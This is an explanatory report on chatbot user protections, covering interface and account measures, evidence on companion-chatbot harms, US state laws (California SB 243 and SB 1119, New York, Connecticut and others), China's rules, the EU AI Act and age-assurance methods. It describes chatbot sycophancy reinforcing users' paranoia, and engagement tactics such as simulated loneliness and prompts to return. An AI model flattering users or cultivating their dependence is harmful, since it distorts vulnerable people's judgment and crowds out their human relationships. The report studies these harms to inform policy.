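# Protecting chatbot users through interface design and policy

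## What harms are at issue and what an interface or a rule can change

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most people use chatbots to look things up or get work done, but many also turn to them for company, advice about their lives or emotional support. A few products, such as Replika and Character.AI, focus on these uses. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Legal definitions vary, and some are broad enough to include general-purpose assistants.

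Companies and legislators who want to protect these users can try to change what the chatbot says, mostly through training. They can also change the conditions of use without changing its answers. For example, a company might tell users that they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after an hour, check ages, give parents some control, or show a helpline number to someone who mentions suicide.

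### The layers of a chatbot product

The bottom layer of a chatbot is the model, a large neural network that takes in and produces text. The developer is the company that trains the model, usually in two stages. The network first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of writing. The developer then adjusts it towards preferred behaviour, often by having people score its answers.

The model also receives instructions from the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The operator may or may not have trained the model. It writes the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before anything the user types. The operator might use it to tell the model to play a pirate, keep to cookery or stay off medical questions. Many products also feed in stored notes from earlier conversations. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues,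 2026) describes the output as depending on the user's message, the conversation so far, the system prompt and any memory store.

The remaining layers surround the conversation. The interface is what the user sees and touches, including the text box, the buttons and any banner or timer. The account holds the user's age, settings, history and perhaps a link to a parent's account. Access rules determine who may use the product, from what age and for how long. Operators write some of these rules, and app stores and legislatures write others.

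| Layer | Who controls it | Example of a protection | User-side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Training the model to flatter less | No |
| Instructions | Operator | Telling the model to recommend professional help | No |
| Interface | Operator | A notice that the user is talking to an AI | Yes |
| Account | Operator, user or parent | A parent's limit on evening use | Yes |
| Rules of access | Operator, app store or legislature | A minimum age | Yes |

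### What counts as a user-side measure

The last column of the table shows whether a measure is user-side. A user-side measure is a protection in the interface, the account or the rules of access that an operator could add or remove without changing how the model answers a given prompt. "Prompt" has to mean the message the user types. If it meant everything the model receives, rewriting the system prompt would also count as user-side, since the network stays the same, and the term would cover nearly everything except training.

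A setting that switches off memory fails the test because it changes the model's answer, even though it sits in the account next to the language and billing options. For example, a user who has spent weeks describing a feud with a sister might type "Should I call her?" The model receives notes about the feud along with the question only if memory is on. Without them, it may have to ask who "her" is. A lock that lets only a parent change the setting passes the test, because it is a rule about the account.

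Suppose an operator runs software that looks for signs of distress and hands the conversation to another model with more careful training. This fails the test for a user-side measure because the user gets a different answer to the same message, even though neither model has changed. If the software only put a helpline number on the screen and left the conversation with the original model, the measure would pass.

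A law that bans flattery is not a rule of access, because an operator can comply only by changing what the chatbot says. A legislature can put this ban in the same bill as a duty to display a notice, but the two need different kinds of checking. An inspector can confirm the notice by opening the app, whereas confirming the absence of flattery requires sampling many answers and arguing about what counts as flattery.

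### How many people use chatbots for company

Chatbot use in general has grown quickly. Pew Research Center polling, covered by the technology site TechSpot in *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Frequent use is growing faster. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reported that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

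Companion use is harder to count because the estimate depends on the definition. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. Rainie's Imagining the Digital Future Center, at Elon University, put such people at 27% of adult internet users. The definition was broad. It covered seven purposes, including amusing or entertaining oneself, which 66% of the group had done in the past six months. Only 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat, which is roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. On a looser question, 38% of the group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, which would be about 10% of adult internet users.

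So the headline figure overstates companionship in the ordinary sense, though even 5% of a country's internet users is a lot of people. In the survey, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI. A measure that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of this use.

### The harms

The first worry is emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for support so heavily that the user is distressed without it or neglects other relationships. Few surveys measure this directly. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. People can miss something a lot and still have a healthy attachment to it, so 24% is at best an upper limit on the share of users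 with one symptom of dependence.

Loss of human contact is a separate harm from dependence, since a person can drift away from friends without feeling dependent on anything. Time with a chatbot may simply replace time with people. Dohnány and colleagues also point out that a chatbot offers conversation with no risk of rejection and no need to negotiate anyone else's wishes. This is a relief in the short run for someone with social anxiety, but it may also remove the practice that would ease the anxiety.

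Chatbots may also make a mental-health crisis worse. Bereaved families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, and two of Dohnány's co-authors, who work in British mental health clinics, describe seeing patients with emerging psychosis or mania in whom chatbot use seemed to play a part. The researchers propose a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a firmer version, which becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to produce its next reply. To test whether this loop was possible, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. The simulation is a proof of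 concept, since no human took part and the prompts told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The researchers stress that how often the loop occurs in real users is unknown.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, operates in that loop, but it can also distort the judgment of people who are well. Someone deciding whether to quit a job or confront a spouse may come away with only a better-phrased version of their first opinion. The tendency probably comes from training, because people who score answers like to hear that they are right, and a model tuned on their scores learns to tell them so. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% said it at times makes them feel less in touch with reality.

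### Evidence of harm and benefit

Opinion on whether chatbots do more good than harm depends on who is asked. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reported that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental-health support. Users themselves are much more positive. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, while 16% said they feel worse. Neither group can know what would have happened without the chatbot, so measuring its effect requires an experiment.

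*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned participants to communicate by text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

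Both results are easy to overinterpret. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the null result only compares ways of using one and can't show that chatbots are harmless. It does give some reason to doubt that swapping voice for text, or steering people away from personal topics, has much effect within a month.

The finding about heavy users is a correlation. Fang and colleagues assigned the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a miserable month may well talk to a chatbot more, and might have ended the month just as miserable without it. Capping hours helps only if the hours themselves cause the harm. To find that out, researchers have to take AI away from some people at random, and at least one trial has now done so.

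Other experiments suggest little effect or a modest benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect. In the week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were less lonely after each daily session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, so the chatbot can't account for the whole decline. Relief after a conversation also doesn't show that someone will be less lonely a year later.

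Only observational studies cover the longer run, and the most detailed ones concern Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users and analysed chat histories from 237 of them. More intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. Using the chatbot mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being, by 0.48 on a standardised scale, and the gap was wider among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, as one would expect if loneliness came before the chatbot use.

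Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the product, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. An operator will therefore not learn much by asking users at sign-up what they want the chatbot for.

Much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users for *Living with AI Companions* and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. Heavy users tended to stay heavy users, and also moved towards more companionship and self-disclosure. Continued engagement was associated with lower well-being, and this association was statistically explained mainly by seeing other people less in person.

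This is the best evidence for the claim that chatbots displace human contact, but it is still fairly weak. The associations along these paths are tiny, about 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so the data can't show whether using chatbots led people to see their friends less or the other way around. Also, 63% of the original sample dropped out. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and although the researchers adjusted for this, they couldn't correct for differences they hadn't measured.

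Loneliness and social use of chatbots quite possibly reinforce each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that surveyed people repeatedly. Those who felt more emotionally isolated at one point used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use then tended to report more isolation. If that holds up, the people most at risk are those who are already lonely when they start using chatbots and who keep using them, and an average over all users will tend to hide the harm to them.

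### Why regulators and companies reach for user-side measures

Regulators are acting before any of this is settled. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general predicament an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. User-side measures seem to avoid this dilemma because they are easy to try. An operator can add a banner or a timer in an ordinary software update, without retraining the model, and remove it if it fails, though a statute requiring it would be harder to repeal. These measures are also easy to inspect. A regulator can require a notice every three hours and then check whether it appears.

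The stronger reason to use interface design and rules is that training is unreliable, whereas a measure such as locking an account at midnight works the same way however badly the model was trained. Dohnány and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that developers can train these harms away. Human raters' scores only roughly measure what is good for a user over months. Developers can't tell what a model has learned by inspecting its network, and they often test it on short simulated conversations, while real ones can run for days. Filters for dangerous content detect an open statement of suicidal intent much more readily than a belief that grows slightly stronger with each exchange.

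But the lock also depends only on elapsed time, so it will interrupt someone practising Spanish just as it will interrupt someone whose paranoia is building. Until then, the model can still flatter the user. Of the four harms, influence through sycophancy is the one user-side measures are least able to reduce, because it comes from the model's answers, which these measures don't change. They can only warn the user or shorten the exposure.

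A measure in one product also doesn't apply when the user switches to another. Nearly half of the companion users in the Elon survey regularly use two or more chatbots, so a person who reaches the limit on one may already be using another. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer may have no operator to apply such measures.

Rules of access also work only if somebody enforces them. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17.

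## Working out which laws apply and what they demand

Operators need to know which notices and timers the law requires before they choose any. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September 2026. California and New York have since added second laws that go much further. More laws will probably follow, because the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, lists about 126 chatbot bills from 37 states in 2026.

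For each law, an operator has to find out whether it covers the product, which users trigger its duties, what it requires, who can enforce it and when it takes effect. The hard case is a general-purpose assistant with memory. Suppose an assistant draws on notes from earlier conversations, and its operator sells it for work and study and has never called it a companion.

### Does the law cover the product?

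California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. The state's first companion-chatbot law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The assistant can do all of this. Its memory lets it pick up a conversation about a divorce where the user left off last week, and a lonely user can chat with it about nothing in particular. Eichen and Leong conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots, regardless of what their makers intended. California exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity and a few similar purposes, but people use the assistant for many other things.

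The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) uses much the same definition but leaves out the phrase about social needs. That definition also covers the assistant.

Oregon and New York instead define a companion by how the chatbot behaves. Under both the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and New York's first law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The system has to do all three. The assistant remembers earlier sessions and will discuss personal matters for as long as the user likes, but it doesn't ask about feelings unprompted. New York also exempts systems designed and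 marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The assistant is therefore probably outside both laws.

A small product change could bring the assistant under the law. If the operator adds a morning greeting such as "Are you still upset about the argument with your sister?", the assistant does all three things on the list, and the operator will find it harder to argue that it designed only a tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) makes a similar point about Oregon, where enough personalisation could bring products not marketed as companions under the law.

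Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions. According to Tobey and colleagues, these states' laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation through text, audio or video, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. The assistant would probably fall under these laws.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is broader still. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts tools for research or technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics, so an assistant that will talk about anything is not exempt. A product can therefore be covered by New York's 2026 law even if the 2025 law does not apply to it.

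### Which users trigger the duties?

Operators owe some duties to users of every age. All twelve states in the comparison by Tobey and colleagues require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, a procedure for recognising signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. In California and Oregon, operators owe adults the disclosure only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If an assistant has a product name and a company logo at the top of the screen, its operator may never owe adults the disclosure.

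Most of the remaining duties depend on the user being a minor, and the laws differ on how much the operator has to know. Under SB 243, these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. Washington's law also covers chatbots directed to minors. Oregon's also covers users the operator has reason to believe are minors, which could include someone who keeps asking for help with eighth-grade homework.

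If a law's duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, operators have a reason not to ask users their age. A popular assistant is bound to have many young users, but an operator that never checks will know about few of them and so have duties to few of them. Some laws therefore require a check. Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age. Georgia does too, but only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

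California's second law, SB 1119, requires operators to either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Apps will usually get the age from a signal that the phone's operating system passes on. New York's second law also requires an age check, but only before an operator offers certain features.

### What does the operator have to show?

The most visible duty is the reminder, an AI disclosure repeated during use. The table compares the main laws.

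| Law | Reminder for adults | Reminder for minors | Duty to establish age | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S3008C | At the start (at most once a day) and every 3 hours | Same as adults | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| New York, S9051B | None added | None added | Yes, before offering any of twelve features | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
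| California, SB 243 | None | Every 3 hours, with a break prompt, for known minors | None | Private suits; $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026; duties to known minors end 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | None | "Periodically", with no interval | Yes, or treat every user as a child | Public prosecutors; private suits for actual harm | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 |
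| Washington, HB 2225 | At the start and every 3 hours | At the start and every hour, for known minors or products directed to minors | None | Consumer Protection Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | None | Every 3 hours, with a break prompt, for known or suspected minors | None | Private suits; $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Every hour or every 3 hours (accounts differ) | Every hour | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | 2027 |

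Every row except Connecticut's follows the text of the statute. For six other states, the figures below come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and from Tobey and colleagues. Operators should check these figures against the statutes before relying on them.

| State | Reminder for adults | Reminder for minors | Duty to establish age | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
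| Colorado | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | Yes, by commercially reasonable methods | 2027 |
| Georgia | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours or every hour (accounts differ) | Yes, in proportion to the risk of explicit content | 2027 |
| Iowa | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | None | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | None | 2027 |
| Idaho | None | Every 3 hours | None | 2027 |
| Nebraska | None | Every 3 hours | None | 2027 |

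Hawaii's law, the twelfth, is already in force. It requires an AI disclosure, but Tobey and colleagues give no interval for it.

Summaries of these laws are often wrong or contradict one another. For instance, PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* reported that SB 243 set no frequency for notices within a session, but the enacted text requires one every three hours for known minors. For Georgia, MultiState lists a three-hour interval for all users, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists one hour for minors and three for adults.

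For Connecticut, the same two organisations report a notice every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) and PPC Land instead describe hourly notices for everyone. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* adds that a continuously visible notice also complies. An operator that doesn't want to rely on either reading can show everyone an hourly notice, which would also satisfy every fixed interval in both tables. The Future of Privacy Forum expects differences between states to lead some companies to adopt this kind of uniform rule.

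An operator also has to decide when to start counting the three hours in California's reminder rule. The rule applies to "continuing" interactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether a short pause restarts the count. Someone may leave the assistant open all day and consult it every forty minutes. If every pause restarts the count, that user will never see a reminder, but if the count runs from the first message, they will see two or three in a working day.

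California, Oregon and Washington also require operators to publish their crisis protocols. Washington requires them to publish the number of crisis referrals in the previous year as well, and Oregon requires a public report by the end of each year. California requires annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027.

Many of the duties concern the chatbot's answers and so are not user-side measures. An operator could therefore show every notice on time and still break both Washington's and Oregon's laws. Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. For minors, it also requires measures against excessive praise designed to foster attachment, simulated loneliness when the user tries to leave, and prompts to come back for emotional support. Oregon's list is shorter and includes rewards or affirmations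 meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot.

### How California's rules changed

SB 243 was much stronger as a draft than as a law. *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 version, says the bill would have required an AI disclosure to users of all ages at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that. Operators would have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results. They would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

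By September, legislators had cut this back. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists the three-hour reminder only among duties to users the operator knows are minors. The law enacted on 13 October 2025 kept that limit and dropped the audits and the rule on rewards. It required operators to tell known minors that they were talking to an AI, give them a reminder every three hours that also suggested a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The crisis protocol and the conditional disclosure still covered adults.

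That autumn Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it might effectively ban minors from using chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he promised to work on a bill the following year that would build on SB 243. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

SB 1119 removes the three-hour reminder. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), rewrites the relevant section of California's code and omits all three duties to known minors. A new chapter replaces them for operators that allow children to use their chatbots. It requires "usage reminders" and an AI notice in language suited to a child, repeated periodically during long interactions, but sets no interval for either.

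The new chapter relies more on time limits. By default, a child can spend at most one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with the operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. A reminder after three hours of continuous use would never appear under these settings, because the session would have ended after one hour.

Eichen and Leong say the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and nothing in the text postpones the deletion of the old duties. The new ones start on 1 July, which leaves a gap. On a literal reading, California will require no recurring reminder for minors in the first half of 2027, and the old duty to take measures against sexually explicit material will lapse too. The duty to determine ages has no later start date either, so it seems to begin six months before most of the protections that depend on it. An operator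 that already shows the three-hour reminder would be sensible to leave it on until July.

The most disruptive default for the assistant concerns memory. Operators must turn off what the statute calls persistent conversational memory for children unless a parent turns it on. They can leave it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, but only with controls that stop it from weakening safety measures, for example by bringing up earlier conversations on risky topics. Storing old chats for users that age to reopen doesn't count as memory, provided the operator doesn't build a lasting profile from them. Operators must also keep push notifications off by default for every child.

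An operator can avoid most of this by barring children, but it then has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. An operator that doesn't determine ages has to apply the child protections, including the one-hour session cap, to all its users, and can change the default settings only for people it knows are adults. Few companies will want to cut off paying adults after an hour, so most will check ages.

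Legislators have also brought back the audits they dropped in 2025, but only to assess child safety. Operators need a first audit by 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that allow child users must also assess its risks to those users and take measures that reasonably mitigate them.

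### New York's twelve barred features

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, mostly regulates what the chatbot says. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Several concern the appearance of a relationship. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has emotions, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Others cover content, including sexually explicit material and the promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse.

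The law also bars encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, and deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine. The attorney general can bar other features that simulate companionship. The last of the twelve barred features is the use of health or personal information that the user supplied more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

An operator may offer these features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to establish that the user isn't one. An adult whose age nobody has checked therefore gets the same restricted product as a child. Adults can't tick a box to confirm their age, because the operator may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must also offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that either doesn't rely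 on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

Before the bill became law, the Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it set two conflicting standards, because it defined a covered minor by the operator's actual knowledge but required age checks for everyone. The drafting is awkward, but the definition makes little practical difference once every user whose age hasn't been checked gets the restricted version. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the law as effectively shifting the burden towards age checks.

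These restrictions change the assistant a great deal. Suppose a 45-year-old in Buffalo told the assistant about a nut allergy last week and now asks for a dinner recipe. The assistant can't take the allergy into account unless the operator has checked the user's age. It also can't give its own opinion on which of two cover letters is better, even if the user asks for it. Neither restriction obviously protects children, and ignoring an allergy could harm a child who has one.

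New York's ban on flattery has no threshold either, whereas California's rule covers only praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour. The attorney general can issue rules that narrow the terms. Until then, a cautious operator will either check ages or give New Yorkers a more reserved assistant.

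The new law leaves the older one in place. A chatbot that meets the older, narrower definition must still show every user a notice at the start and every three hours, even after an age check.

### Connecticut's "capable of" test

Most states require operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful outputs to minors, so compliance depends on the operator's conduct. Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to encourage disordered eating, filters the answers and fixes failures when it learns of them. If the chatbot still produces a bad answer once in 100,000 conversations, the company has a good argument that it complied.

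Connecticut's law, as DLA Piper describes it, bars an operator from providing a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. That conduct also includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. One failure in 100,000 might be enough to show that a chatbot is capable of the conduct, however hard the operator worked to prevent it.

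The words "reasonably foreseeable" soften this, since an operator isn't responsible for something nobody could have predicted. But an operator's own testing may also be used against it, because a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and records a rare failure will struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. Courts could avoid this result by reading "capable of" to mean something like "reasonably likely to", though they don't have to read it that way under the plain wording.

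California came close to adopting a similar test. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which Newsom vetoed, would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of listed harms. His worry about a ban applies equally to Connecticut's test, because no developer can currently guarantee that a general-purpose model will never produce a particular kind of answer. If read strictly, the test would leave the assistant's operator little choice but to keep minors out or give them a much narrower product.

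### Who can enforce the laws?

Users injured by a violation of California's SB 243 or Oregon's law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters because it is hard to put a dollar figure on the loss caused by a missing reminder. If a chatbot failed to show three required reminders to a user its operator knew was a minor, that user might claim $3,000 without proving a loss of that size, but would still have to show some injury that resulted from the violation.

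Washington treats a violation of its AI companion law as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists the possible consequences as injunctions, payment of the plaintiff's legal fees, and actual damages, which a court can triple. Because the law sets no fixed sum for damages, someone with a small or unprovable loss has less reason to sue.

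SB 1119 makes private suits harder than SB 243 did. A child must have suffered actual harm, a financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Operators face a larger threat from public prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left the session cap off for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million.

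In New York, the attorney general enforces both laws. The first allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the second allows up to $25,000 per violation. Its text doesn't settle whether each flattering reply is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 replies could lead to $25 million in penalties. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

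A chatbot that falls outside every definition is still subject to general law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their ordinary consumer protection laws (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has gone further than any US state in regulating adults' attachment to chatbots. Its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's personality, thought patterns and way of communicating in order to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not cater excessively to users of any age, induce emotional dependence in them or damage their real relationships.

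The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Providers must identify minors and move them into a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use and block particular characters.

Accounts differ on which users must receive break reminders under China's AI companion rules. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes a reminder for every user after two hours of continuous use, and a separate, prominent warning when the provider detects overdependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists both the pop-up and the two-hour reminder as duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. The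 first reading is safer for a provider to follow. It also makes the reminder simpler to build, because a timer can trigger it without the provider having to judge who is dependent.

China's fines are small, with a maximum that Latham & Watkins puts at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that endanger life and health and have harmful consequences. But regulators can also suspend a service or stop it from registering new users. Providers have to file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check the filing before they list an app, so a provider that skips it may never be listed, whereas a US operator can launch first and defend itself in court later.

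The largest companies responded by withdrawing features. ByteDance's Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had around 166 million. Both companies announced in early July that they would shut down user-built personas, the custom characters people had created as friends or lovers, around the date the Measures took effect. Tencent had already done so on Yuanbao on 30 June. Just Security describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives and others angry at losing a companion of two years with ten days' notice, though some parents were relieved.

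The withdrawal may have moved some of this use elsewhere. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its persona app, where adults could still have companions. According to its privacy policy of 15 July, Maoxiang "may" require age verification, and minor mode was not on by default. Smaller persona apps also kept running. A user who cared enough about a persona to rebuild it may therefore have ended up on an app with weaker checks.

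All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants. The Measures exclude question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, so they probably don't cover the running example unless enough users start treating it as a confidant. The Measures don't define how much emotional interaction brings a service under them, so providers have to judge. They also don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to services run from abroad.

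### The EU and the US federal government

The European Union's duty covers many more products but demands less of each. Article 50 of its AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers the assistant whether or not anyone uses it for company. The disclosure must come by the first interaction, and Article 50 sets no interval for repeating it. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

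The United States has no equivalent federal statute. The Future of Privacy Forum names three proposals in Congress: the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act, which is part of a larger package called the KIDS Act. In late October 2026, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of using chatbots as companions. According to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

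Congress could still override the states. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state laws, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his warning doesn't repeal their laws. Operators therefore have to prepare for the state duties that begin on 1 January 2027, unless Congress or a court blocks them first. A successful challenge might remove only part of a law, because California, Washington and New York have all included clauses that keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one provision.

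## Finding out a user's age

Many of the duties in these laws depend on whether a user is a minor, so operators need a way to tell. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications and found that researchers use "age verification" for anything from validating a passport to accepting whatever birth date a child types in. An operator buying an age check should therefore ask what evidence the result is based on, because the chatbot receives the same "over 18" result whether the user showed a passport or ticked a box.

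| Method | What the user does | What others learn | Usual way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Types a birth date or ticks a box | The stated age | Lying |
| Identity document | Photographs a document, often with a selfie | Name, birth date, photo, document details | A borrowed or fake document |
| Facial estimation | Takes a selfie | An image of the face | Repeated tries, an older person's face, a fake video feed |
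| Voice estimation | Speaks | A recording | Repeated tries, an older person's voice |
| Behavioural prediction | Nothing | Inferences from existing account data | A parent's account |
| Age signal | Enters an age once, when setting up a device | An age bracket | A false age at setup, or someone else's device |
| Cryptographic proof | Obtains a credential once, then approves each request | Only that the user is over 18 | An adult's phone |
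| No check, minors' version for all | Nothing | Nothing | Another product |

### Asking for a birth date or a document

Asking users to state their age takes a few seconds but identifies only the children who answer honestly, as the number of under-13s already using chatbots suggests. A stated age is still useful when it would restrict the user's access. Few adults pretend to be 14, so an operator can safely act on a user's claim to be a minor.

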